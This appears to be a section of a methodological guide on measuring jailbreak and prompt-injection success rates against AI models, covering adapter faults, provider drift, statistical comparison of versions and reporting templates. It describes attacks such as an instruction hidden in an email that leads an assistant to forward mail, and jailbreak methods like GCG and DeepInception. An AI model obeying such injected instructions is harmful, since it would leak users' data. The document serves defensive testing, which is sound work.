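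For untested attacks, the number of families matters more than the number of attacks. If every attack from two held-out families fails, the zero-success formula gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the share of families that could succeed. With ten held-out families, the bound is 26%. Both bounds assume that the families are a random sample of those that attackers will use, and that the team tested each one often enough to notice if it worked.

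He, Wang and colleagues tested their defence on tasks and attack methods they had not used in training. Zorz reports that ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Adaptive attackers, which rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts, succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The near-zero rate for an unfamiliar family of attacks was evidence of a better defence, but it did not hold against attackers that could keep revising their attempts.

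A family also stops being held out once a developer trains on it or publishes it where it may end up in future training data. Kaur therefore proposes that independent organisations maintain private collections of test cases and control who can use them.

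## Does a result hold when the adapter, model version or settings change?

A result often doesn't hold when the adapter, model version or settings change, even if the tester sends the same attacks. The adapter determines what text reaches the model and how much of the reply reaches the judge. The company serving the model can also change it between tests.

### What an adapter does, and how each step can fail

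The adapter first formats the conversation. A chat model reads a single string of tokens, in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. A model may respond differently if the layout of these markers, called a chat template, doesn't match the one from its training. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran an automated attack called GCG against Llama 3.1 8B while varying details of this kind. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded at least once. Each row after the first changes one thing.

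| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, system message, 16-bit numbers | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Model's numbers rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A careful researcher might choose any of these setups. Quantisation, which rounds the model's numbers, makes it cheaper to run. Beyer and colleagues say that it lowered the attack success rate by 14 points, but their comparison is with the Hugging Face row, which also uses a different template. With the template unchanged, the drop is 6 points, which could easily be due to chance in a test of 100 requests. In a separate test on Llama 2, mishandling the invisible token for a space cut the attack's success rate by 28%.

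The adapter also adds the system prompt. Omitting it had the largest effect in the table and made the model look safer, so testers can't assume that a missing system prompt only exaggerates the risk.

The adapter gives the model its tools. If it doesn't connect the email assistant to the tool that sends mail, the assistant can't forward anything, and all ten runs will count as failed attacks.

The adapter then sets the sampling options. If it leaves one out, the service uses its own default. These options may affect the variation between runs more than the average success rate. For the small model OLMo 3 7B, Latif and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe responses stayed broadly stable up to a temperature of 1 and rose moderately at higher temperatures.

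When the adapter sends a request, a cache may return a stored copy of an earlier reply instead of passing the request to the model. Twenty runs of a case with a true success rate of 30% will then all get the same reply, so the measured rate will be either 0% or 100%. Some services also use semantic caching, which can return a stored reply to a request that resembles an earlier one, so even reworded attacks may get the same reply.

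Memory can also carry over between runs. According to *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale*, PyRIT stores every prompt, response and score so that attacks over several turns can use the earlier context. If a test program continued an old conversation instead of starting a new one, the model's input would include any earlier refusal, which could make another refusal more likely.

The adapter also has to handle errors. If a server is overloaded and the adapter passes on an empty reply, a judge that looks for harmful content will record a failed attack, while one that only checks for refusal phrases will record a success. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, automatically counts empty responses as refusals because a provider's filter may have blocked the request. That is reasonable when a filter caused the empty response, but not when a server failed. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark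 for models that handle text and images, at least separates refusals written by the model from cases where the system returns an error message or nothing.

Software can't always identify what went wrong. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that some providers marked replies as successful when they were empty or contained an error message.

If the adapter resends an attack once after a refusal, each trial can include two attempts, so an attack with a 30% success rate per attempt will succeed in 51% of trials.

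Finally, the adapter extracts the reply and passes it to the judge. If it limits the reply to 100 tokens, it may cut off the harmful part and pass on only a harmless introduction. Beyer and colleagues note that reply length affects the attack success rate and that studies have no common standard for it. They think the most realistic choice is to judge the whole reply, up to the point where the model stops.

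### Checking the adapter with known answers

A tester can expose many of these faults with two controls, which are cases where the correct result is known. The first, a known-vulnerable target, is a small program that replaces the assistant and always obeys the hidden instruction, so the success rate should be 100%. The second, a known-harmless input, is an ordinary email with no hidden instruction. When the tester sends it to the real assistant, the result should be a normal summary and no successes.

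The controls work better if the vulnerable target keeps a copy of everything it receives and puts a new serial number in each reply.

| Fault | What the vulnerable target shows | What the harmless email shows |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter cuts off long emails | Long attacks fail | The summary leaves out the end of the email |
| The mail tool is missing | Every attack fails | Nothing unusual |
| The adapter reports server errors as refusals | Nothing unusual, because the target doesn't use the provider's servers | The assistant seems to refuse an innocent email |
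| The adapter cuts off replies | The judge misses successes that come late in the reply | The summary stops in the middle of a sentence |
| A cache copies replies | Serial numbers repeat, if the cache is in the adapter | Summaries match word for word |
| Memory carries over | The saved input includes an earlier email | The summary may mention an earlier email |

The tester needs both controls, because each detects faults that the other misses. Neither is likely to detect a slightly wrong chat template or a quantised model, because the assistant could still summarise an innocent email correctly in either case.

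The timing of the controls also matters. Suppose the servers return errors on 8% of calls. If the errors are independent, 20 harmless control emails have about a 19% chance of all passing without an error. If the errors all come in the last hour, 20 controls sent at the start of the day will miss them. Spreading the controls through the test is therefore safer.

### A study of 400 repeated runs

The error rate in that example comes from *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), which tested four models as attackers rather than targets. Each model tried 100 times to break into a deliberately insecure test machine. A program called an orchestrator passed the model's commands to the machine and returned the output. A run counted as a complete success if the model got into all three services on the machine.

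| Model | Complete successes in 100 runs | Most common reason for other runs to fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Gave up early (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | Server errors (39 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | Reached the limit of 25 turns (23 runs) |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B | 25 | Declared the task finished too early (52 runs) |

The orchestrator recorded server errors as refusals by Claude, and an early draft of the paper reported that Claude refused in 42% of runs. Erdem withdrew the claim after checking the logs and finding that all 91 supposed refusals, out of 1,135 calls, were the same overload error from Anthropic's servers. The errors arrived after about half a second, whereas real responses took between 2 and 5 seconds. In one run, Claude had cooperated for four turns before the error appeared.

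The errors also affect the success rate. Of Claude's 100 runs, 42 contained at least one error, and only three of those succeeded. The other 58 all succeeded. The estimated success rates count interrupted runs as failures, although Erdem writes that the errors don't bias them. Claude's 61% therefore reflects an overloaded server and software that didn't retry, as well as the model itself. Without the errors, Claude might well have ranked above Gemini. Leaving out the affected runs wouldn't fully correct for this, because errors had more chances to occur in longer runs.

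The errors became more common during the night of the test. Claude got into one of the services in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50. The other three models showed no such trend. A tester who stopped after 50 runs would have reached a quite different conclusion about Claude.

The orchestrator also affected the results by repeating its request if a model refused in the first two turns, and by prompting models to move on when they repeated themselves or stayed too long on one stage. Erdem reports no refusals in 400 runs, which means that no model kept refusing after a second request. The turn limit mattered too. GPT-4o-mini reached it in 72 runs, including 49 in which it had already succeeded, so its 56% is a success rate within 25 turns.

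Some settings differed between models by accident. Erdem meant to run all four at a temperature of 0.3, but the orchestrator omitted the setting for Claude, which ran at Anthropic's default of 1.0. The orchestrator also sent the three commercial models only the opening messages and the ten most recent ones, while Qwen, which ran locally, received the whole conversation. Qwen reused information from an earlier step in 57% of runs, GPT-4o-mini in 49%, and Claude and Gemini in none. The shortened history may explain the results for Claude and Gemini, but GPT-4o-mini had the same limit.

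In 398 of the 400 runs, one of the tools reused results it had kept from earlier runs. Erdem estimates that this saved up to 30 seconds per run and didn't affect the number of turns.

Even with these problems, the study shows how much repeated runs can vary. Among the three models that ran at the same temperature, GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences of stages in 100 runs, Qwen 69 and Gemini 48. GPT-4o-mini's 56 successful runs each took a different route to the same verdict. The study used old models and a single target, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

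*ARIA* (2026), which tests car entertainment systems, found a similar pattern in ordinary software testing. It ran six scenarios five times each, and most of the variation came from runs that ended in an error after too many retries or steps. Within each scenario, all the runs that reached a verdict reached the same one. A low agreement score can therefore reflect unreliable test software rather than an unpredictable model.

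*Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers who scanned unchanged code twice with the same model version and got different numbers of findings. It attributes the difference to ordinary sampling, but recommends changing the software around the model rather than just lowering the temperature. Over a long task, using fixed rules for some decisions does more to make runs consistent than making each decision slightly more predictable.

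### Reasoning modes, browsers and harnesses

Changing a single setting can change a result as much as changing the model. In Cisco's multi-turn test, Conley and Chang measured an attack success rate of 88.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on. The mode is off by default, and according to Help Net Security, no public benchmark or model card that the Cisco team reviewed shows this kind of difference between modes. A buyer who read a test of the reasoning version and then used the default would face about twice the attack success rate reported in that test.

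Reasoning doesn't always make a model safer. Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in several styles and recorded the rate of unsafe responses for the most effective style. Across sizes of Qwen3, that rate was 97.9% to 99.1% with reasoning and 92.6% to 95.3% without. These are worst-case rates and the gap is small, but a tester still can't use results from one model to assume whether reasoning will raise or lower the rate in another.

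Results also depend on how an agent connects to its tools. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex with a browser connection it built itself, a thin layer over ordinary Chrome commands such as opening a page. It didn't test the browser extensions that Anthropic and OpenAI provide, which have their own safeguards, so it has no success rate for agents that use those extensions. Anthropic therefore describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model rather than of every safeguard a customer might have.

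Success rates in that test also differed between tasks where the tools returned text and tasks where the agent had to work from screenshots. OpenAI's models did worse on the browser tasks. The overall rate of 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol with automated review therefore depends partly on the suite's mix of the two task types. A company whose agents only read text files would need the rate for the text tasks.

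The largest documented effect of this kind comes from a test of ability. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models cope with unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that runs the model through the test. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Solving puzzles isn't the same as resisting attacks, so the 37-point gap doesn't predict how much a change of harness would affect an attack success rate. But an attack that requires an agent to complete a long task could also depend on the harness.

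### One model name, several services

Many companies serve open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the same model can respond differently depending on which company serves it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 services that each offered one of four Llama models, from nine providers in total. They found that 11 gave responses detectably different from those produced by the weights Meta had published.

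Their test collects responses to the same prompts from two sources, A and B, and measures how often pairs of responses have the same character in the same position. The distance between the sources is

similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

If responses match 40% of the time within A, 44% within B and 36% between the two, the distance is 0.40 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.36, or 0.12. If both sources served the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the responses between the two groups and recalculates it. Gao and colleagues used about ten responses for each of 20 to 25 prompts, which cost less than a dollar per audit.

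Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The Perplexity version's responses also seemed less varied, which would make repeated runs agree more often. Only two of the nine providers, Fireworks AI (semantic caching) and Together AI (quantisation), had disclosed optimisations that could alter responses. Together's services nevertheless passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together.

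The summer 2024 audit used encyclopedia text, coding problems and general instructions. It shows that services with the same model name can differ, but it didn't measure whether they refuse different requests. Li and colleagues list several possible changes that could affect refusals, including added safety filters, rewritten prompts and different default settings, but didn't measure them. They work for AI Ping, which routes customers' requests between providers and so has an interest in showing that providers differ.

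*RefusalBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a refusal may come from the service rather than the model. Anthropic's models refused biology questions far more often than other companies' models, and nearly all the strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code. The paper concludes that the difference is best understood as a feature of how customers access the model, not of its weights.

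When a study accesses models through different routes, any difference between the models could come partly from the routes. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) accessed GPT-4.1 nano directly through OpenAI, but used OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast. The routes were chosen based on availability and cost.

Providers can also change a service after the test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It recorded the probabilities each model gave to its first token, which shift when a provider changes the model or the software that runs it. It found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 services, or about 15% of those monitored. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be the most stable. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI,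 declined to give details when asked, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

These changes are suspected but unconfirmed, and some may not have affected refusals. The customer can't tell whether a change happened or had that effect. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model a company evaluated for its compliance documents may not be the one its customers receive.

A tester can watch for changes by sending a fixed set of prompts with every test and comparing the responses with earlier ones. Gao and colleagues' method can make this comparison, with the earlier responses as source A. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a cheaper method that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts whose responses are especially sensitive to small changes in the model, then monitors only those. The researchers report that it costs a thirtieth as much as the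 next cheapest method of its kind. A detected change doesn't show that the attack success rate has changed, but it is a good reason to rerun the attacks.

### Measuring the adapter's share of the variation

A tester can measure how much the adapter matters with a crossed design, in which every case runs through every adapter several times. Suppose the tester sends four emails through three adapters, with ten runs for each combination. The table shows the number of successes.

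| | Adapter A | Adapter B | Adapter C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Email 2 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 73% |
| Email 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7% |
| Email 4 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 43% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 17.5% | 39% |

Adapter C finds far fewer successes than the other two. Some of that could be chance, so the tester has to separate the adapters' own variation from the rest. The variance of the three adapter averages is 0.035. To see how much of this is noise, the tester predicts each combination's success rate by adding its email's average to its adapter's average and subtracting the overall average. For email 4 and adapter C, the prediction is 43% + 17.5% − 39%, or about 22%, but the observed rate is zero. The tester squares these leftovers, adds them up and divides by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1), or 6, which gives 0.021. The variance due to the adapters is then

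0.035 − 0.021/4 = 0.030

The division by four is needed because each adapter's average covers four emails. A variance of 0.030 means that an adapter's average typically differs from the average for all adapters by about 17 percentage points.

By similar calculations, about 61% of the variance in a single trial comes from differences between runs of the same combination, 26% from the emails and 11% from the adapters. The last 2% comes from adapters that affect some emails more than others. Adding runs or emails doesn't reduce the variance from the adapter. With 50 emails and 100 runs of each through one adapter, the typical error from the choice of emails and the runs would fall to about 4 points, but the error from the adapter would still be 17 points.

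With only one adapter, the tester can't estimate this error, because there is no second adapter average to compare with the first and the variance formula would divide by zero. A tester who had only adapter C would see 7 successes in 40 runs and calculate a 95% interval of about 9% to 32% for these emails. The tester couldn't tell from this data that the success rate is 50% with two other adapters.

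Three adapters still give a very rough estimate. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the true typical difference could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Adapters are also not a random sample, so the 17 points are best treated as a warning. The tester should look for the cause, for example by sending the known-vulnerable target through adapter C. If C loses replies, the tester should repair it and run the emails again rather than average its results with the others. If all three adapters work correctly but imitate different products, the operator should use the one closest to its own.

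The order of the runs also matters. If the tester finishes all the runs through one adapter before starting the next, a server failure or an unannounced update could affect only one of them and look like a fault in that adapter. Alternating between the adapters avoids this. Erdem ran each model in a single block, and the overloaded servers affected only Claude. Erdem also tested each model with only one set of software settings, so the study can't show how much of the difference between models came from those settings.

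## How can repeated runs compare two versions, and what should be reported?

Repeated runs are best suited to comparing two versions of a system on the same cases, with the same adapter and judge, so that the version is the only intended difference. If the claim covers only the tested cases, it doesn't matter that they aren't a random sample of attacks.

Suppose the attack in the email case succeeded in six of ten runs before an update and in two of ten after it. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. If the update changed nothing, the eight successes were equally likely to fall on any eight of the 20 runs. There are 125,970 ways to choose eight runs from 20, and 10,695 of them (8.5%) put six or more successes before the update. Counting splits at least as uneven in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of about 0.17,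 which is above the 0.05 threshold researchers usually use to call a difference significant.

These runs don't show that the update had no effect, either. A 95% interval for the change in success rate goes from a rise of 2 percentage points to a fall of 67. With six successes before the update, only zero successes after it would have been a significant change (p = 0.01). With 20 runs per version, the same proportions (12 successes, then 4) would give p = 0.02.

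If the old version is still available, the tester should run it again and alternate it with the new one, as in a comparison of adapters.

### Pairing by case

A suite can reveal a change too small to detect in any single case. Suppose the tester runs each of eight emails ten times on each version.

| Email | Successes before | Successes after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
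| 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 55% | 35% | 20 points |

None of these falls is significant by itself; the smallest p-value is 0.14, for email 2. But all seven counts that changed went down. If the update had no effect, each of those seven counts was as likely to rise as to fall. That gives 128 equally likely patterns of rises and falls, and only two of them have all seven changes in the same direction, so the p-value is 2/128, or 0.016.

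Pairing helps because each email's difficulty cancels out. The standard error of the average fall is the standard deviation of the eight falls (15 points) divided by the square root of eight, or 5.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of 7 to 33 points. If the tester treated the two columns as unrelated groups of emails, the standard error would be 17 points, and a fall of 20 points could easily arise by chance.

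A tester can only do this with a separate result for each case, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the outcome for every request. Many reports give only an average instead.

### False alarms in a large suite

Operators also want to know which cases got worse. Suppose a suite has 200 emails, each with a true success rate of 30% on both versions, and the tester flags any email that succeeds at least three more times in ten runs on the new version than in ten runs on the old one. The tester will flag about 11% of the emails, or about 22, by chance alone, even though none of them got worse.

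The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.025% here. With ten runs per version, an email that never succeeded before the update would have to succeed at least nine times afterwards to be flagged. The correction would remove nearly all the false alarms but also miss most real regressions.

A better method is to use the first runs only to flag emails for retesting, then collect new runs of those emails on both versions and calculate the result from the new runs alone. Emails flagged by chance will tend to return to 30%. The correction has to cover about 22 tests instead of 200, and the tester can run each email more times.

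### Detecting a small difference

The power of a comparison is the probability that it gives a significant result when a difference of a given size is real. For two independent groups, the number of trials needed in each for 80% power is about

6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The factor 6.18 applies to a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for an improvement.

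| True rates | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 30% and 15% | 93 |
| 10% and 5% | 340 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 3,679 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 37,000 |

The third row matches Kaur's figure for comparing two models. A two-sided test, which also allows for the new model being worse, needs about 4,670 prompts per model. The chance of detecting this difference is only 22.6% with AdvBench's 520 prompts, and 59.3% with the largest suite Kaur examined, which has 2,100 items. A finding of "no significant difference" between two models on AdvBench is therefore weak evidence that they are equally safe.

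Kaur points out that a suite too small for this comparison can still be large enough to put a useful upper bound on one model's rate.

The figure of 3,679 assumes independent groups, so it is too high for some paired tests. Suppose every prompt either always or never succeeds, and an update fixes half of the 1% that succeed and creates no new weaknesses. By the same pairing argument as for the emails, five fixed prompts and no newly broken ones would be significant in a one-sided test. About 1,350 prompts would give an 80% chance of finding at least five fixed prompts. This is close to a best case, because random variation between runs makes the pairs less informative.

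### Pass rules

Teams that test every release often reduce the results to a pass or a fail. Under a rule such as "pass if none of five runs succeeds", a case with a 10% success rate still passes 59% of the time. The table gives the probability that a case passes under four rules.

| Rule | True rate 1% | True rate 5% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successes in 5 runs | 95% | 77% | 59% | 17% |
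| No successes in 10 runs | 90% | 60% | 35% | 3% |
| No successes in 29 runs | 75% | 23% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| At most 1 success in 10 runs | 99.6% | 91% | 74% | 15% |

A team should first decide which success rate it wants to catch and how often it can accept a false alarm, then look for a rule that meets both requirements. The 29-run rule blocks 95% of cases with a 10% success rate, but it also blocks a quarter of cases with a 1% rate.

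False alarms become more likely as a suite grows. If each of 50 cases has a 1% attack success rate and must show no successes in five runs, the whole suite passes only 8% of the time. Relaxing the rule to require that attacks fail in 95% of all 250 runs could let the suite pass even if one attack succeeded in all five of its runs, because those five are only 2% of the total. A separate limit on successes for each case avoids this.

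### Why rerunning only the failures biases the result

When a release fails its security test, an engineer may suspect bad luck and run the failed cases again. A case with a 30% success rate passes the five-run rule 17% of the time. If the engineer repeats the five runs up to twice and accepts the first clean set, the chance of a pass rises to 42%. With unlimited retries, any case with a success rate below 100% will eventually pass.

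The same habit distorts the measured rate. If the engineer reruns each successful attack once and keeps only the second verdict, an attack with a 30% success rate will appear to have a rate of 9%. Failed attempts are never rerun, so the errors can only lower the measured rate.

Rerunning is harmless if the team decided in advance how many runs to make and counts all of them. Repeating a run that ended in a server error is also reasonable, as long as the record includes the error. Kaur recommends deciding before the test on the sampling plan, the decision criteria, the harm categories and the rates that the test should be able to detect.

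A team that wants to stop early can use a sequential test, which sets the stopping rule in advance. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester chooses an acceptable attack success rate and an unacceptable one, such as 5% and 30%. The tester then tracks how many times more likely the results so far would be under the unacceptable rate than under the acceptable one. This ratio starts at 1. Each successful attack multiplies it by 6 (0.30/0.05), and each failed attack by about 0.74 (0.70/0.95). The case fails the test when the ratio reaches 19 and passes when it falls to 1/19.

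Under this rule, a case passes after ten failed attacks in a row and fails if two of the first four attacks succeed. The rule wrongly blocks a case with a 5% attack success rate about 5% of the time, and wrongly passes a case with a 30% rate about as often. A test with a fixed number of runs needs 24 to keep errors this rare, roughly twice the sequential test's average. Neither test keeps errors this rare for success rates in between, such as 10%.

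Checking Fisher's test after every few runs and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 is not valid, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm and the overall false alarm rate rises above 5%.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to be a valid measurement of the quantity it is meant to estimate.

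One comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues question comes from a large study of 17 jailbreak methods. Each method had about 50 tries per request, but the baseline, the plain request without a jailbreak, had only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave each plain request 50 tries on Llama 2 7B Chat, 83% succeeded at least once. The study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two experiments used different judges. The repeated requests also ran at a temperature of 2, where the judge may have counted incoherent text as a success. Even so, the baseline should get as many tries as the jailbreaks.

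The second condition can fail even when both versions have the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that attackers can break 50% of the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge correctly flags more of the successful attacks on the second system but also wrongly flags more of the failed ones. They also cite a real case in which judges often labeled a harmless kind of response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that error with other models.

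An update can cause the same problem by changing how an assistant words its refusals, so the tester should check the judge against human labels on responses from both versions. Replacing the judge between versions is worse, since Erez and colleagues found that this could change the success rate even when the responses stayed the same.

### A ranking that reversed

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the number and arrangement of tries can matter. They compared two attacks on Vicuna, using the same 50 requests and the Qwen3 judge. DeepInception wraps a request in a fictional story, while the rewriting attack repeatedly rephrases the request in response to refusals.

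| Setup | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds each) |
| Revised | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting led by 32 points in the original setup and trailed by 50 points in the revised one. With 50 requests, random variation in individual responses is unlikely to explain gaps this large. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the whole experiment and don't claim statistical significance.

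The result also doesn't show that the number of responses caused the reversal. Rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its tries, and a search that begins badly may never recover. The revised setup doesn't give the two attacks equal amounts of computation either, because rewriting makes extra calls to the model to rephrase requests and check for refusals. The fairest comparison would report both attacks at several budgets.

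### Repeat settings in common tools

Garak sends each prompt five times by default. Testers can reduce the number to save time, but garak's documentation recommends at least two because a single response can miss behaviour that appears only sometimes. The tool reports the share of all responses that count as successful and an any-of-k rate, which it calls hit@k. An example in garak's *Reporting* shows five prompts with a hit@1 of 20% and a hit@5 of 100%.

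Garak adds 95% confidence intervals when it has at least 30 results. It calculates them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results and measuring how much the rate varies. *Reporting* doesn't specify whether the resampling keeps responses to the same prompt together. If it doesn't, five responses to each of six prompts would count as 30 independent results, and the interval could be too narrow.

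Repeated runs are called "epochs" in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Inspect combines the runs of each case into one score, then averages over the cases, according to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*. It combines the runs by taking their mean unless the tester chooses another method, such as an any-of-k rate, an all-of-k rate, the most common score or the highest score, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*.

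Reporting the most common score across runs can hide successful attacks, as Larsen's majority labels did. Reporting the highest score is even riskier if the tester gives 1 point for resisting the attack, because a system that resists only once in five runs then gets the full score. Inspect also offers Wilson intervals and standard errors that account for groups of related cases.

Promptfoo, another testing tool, has a repeat option that sets how many times each test runs. According to Promptfoo's *Command line*, the program signals a failure if any test fails, unless the user sets a lower pass rate. The reference doesn't cover how the program combines repeats of one test, so a tester should export the individual results and count them. Another option stops the program from reading saved results, so each repeat is a new run.

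Promptfoo can also rerun only the tests that failed in an earlier evaluation. This helps check a repair, but the new results shouldn't replace the old ones when calculating a success rate. Another option reruns only the tests that ended in errors, which is safer after a server failure.

### A worked test record

Developers rarely publish enough detail for readers to check these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents showed how strongly repeated or related trials were correlated.

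Kaur proposes a reporting template for tests that find no successes. The record below adapts it to the invented comparison of eight emails and adds some items from Nguyen and colleagues' list of what another researcher would need to repeat a test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question, fixed before the test | Does version 4.2 reduce the average success rate on these eight emails? |
| Attack and success condition | Instruction hidden in an email; a message from the mailbox reaches the tester's address within ten minutes |
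| Cases and trials | 8 emails, 10 runs each on both versions, 160 runs in total; every run from a fresh start |
| Successes per email, version 4.1 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 5, 3, 2, 0 (44 of 80) |
| Successes per email, version 4.2 | 9, 5, 6, 3, 4, 0, 1, 0 (28 of 80) |
| Emails with at least one success | 7 of 8 before, 6 of 8 after |
| Judge | Fixed rule that checks the tester's inbox; people confirmed 40 of 40 sampled successes and 40 of 40 sampled failures, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 7.2% for each verdict |
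| Configuration | Exact model versions, system prompt, mail and calendar tools, temperature 1, no fixed seed, provider's filters on, adapter version 2.3, cache off; full settings saved with the results |
| Controls | Known-vulnerable target: 20 successes in 20 runs; harmless email: 20 normal summaries in 20 runs |
| Errors and retries | 3 server errors, each rerun once; logs kept |
| Dates and order | 5 and 6 October 2026, alternating between versions |
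| Result | Average fall of 20 points, 95% interval 7 to 33 points, p = 0.016 |
| Claim and scope | Version 4.2 forwarded messages less often than 4.1 on these eight emails in this configuration. Six of the emails still worked at least once. The test doesn't cover other attacks, configurations or later versions. |

The counts for each email take up only two lines, but they let a reader calculate any of the usual measures and see differences between emails that the average hides. Email 1 still works nine times in ten, so an attacker who knows it has lost very little.

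If no attack had succeeded, the tester would need to record an upper bound on the success rate instead of the interval for its fall, and a second upper bound that allows for similarity between runs of the same email. Kaur's template also includes the smallest effect the tester planned to detect and the rate at which the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe.
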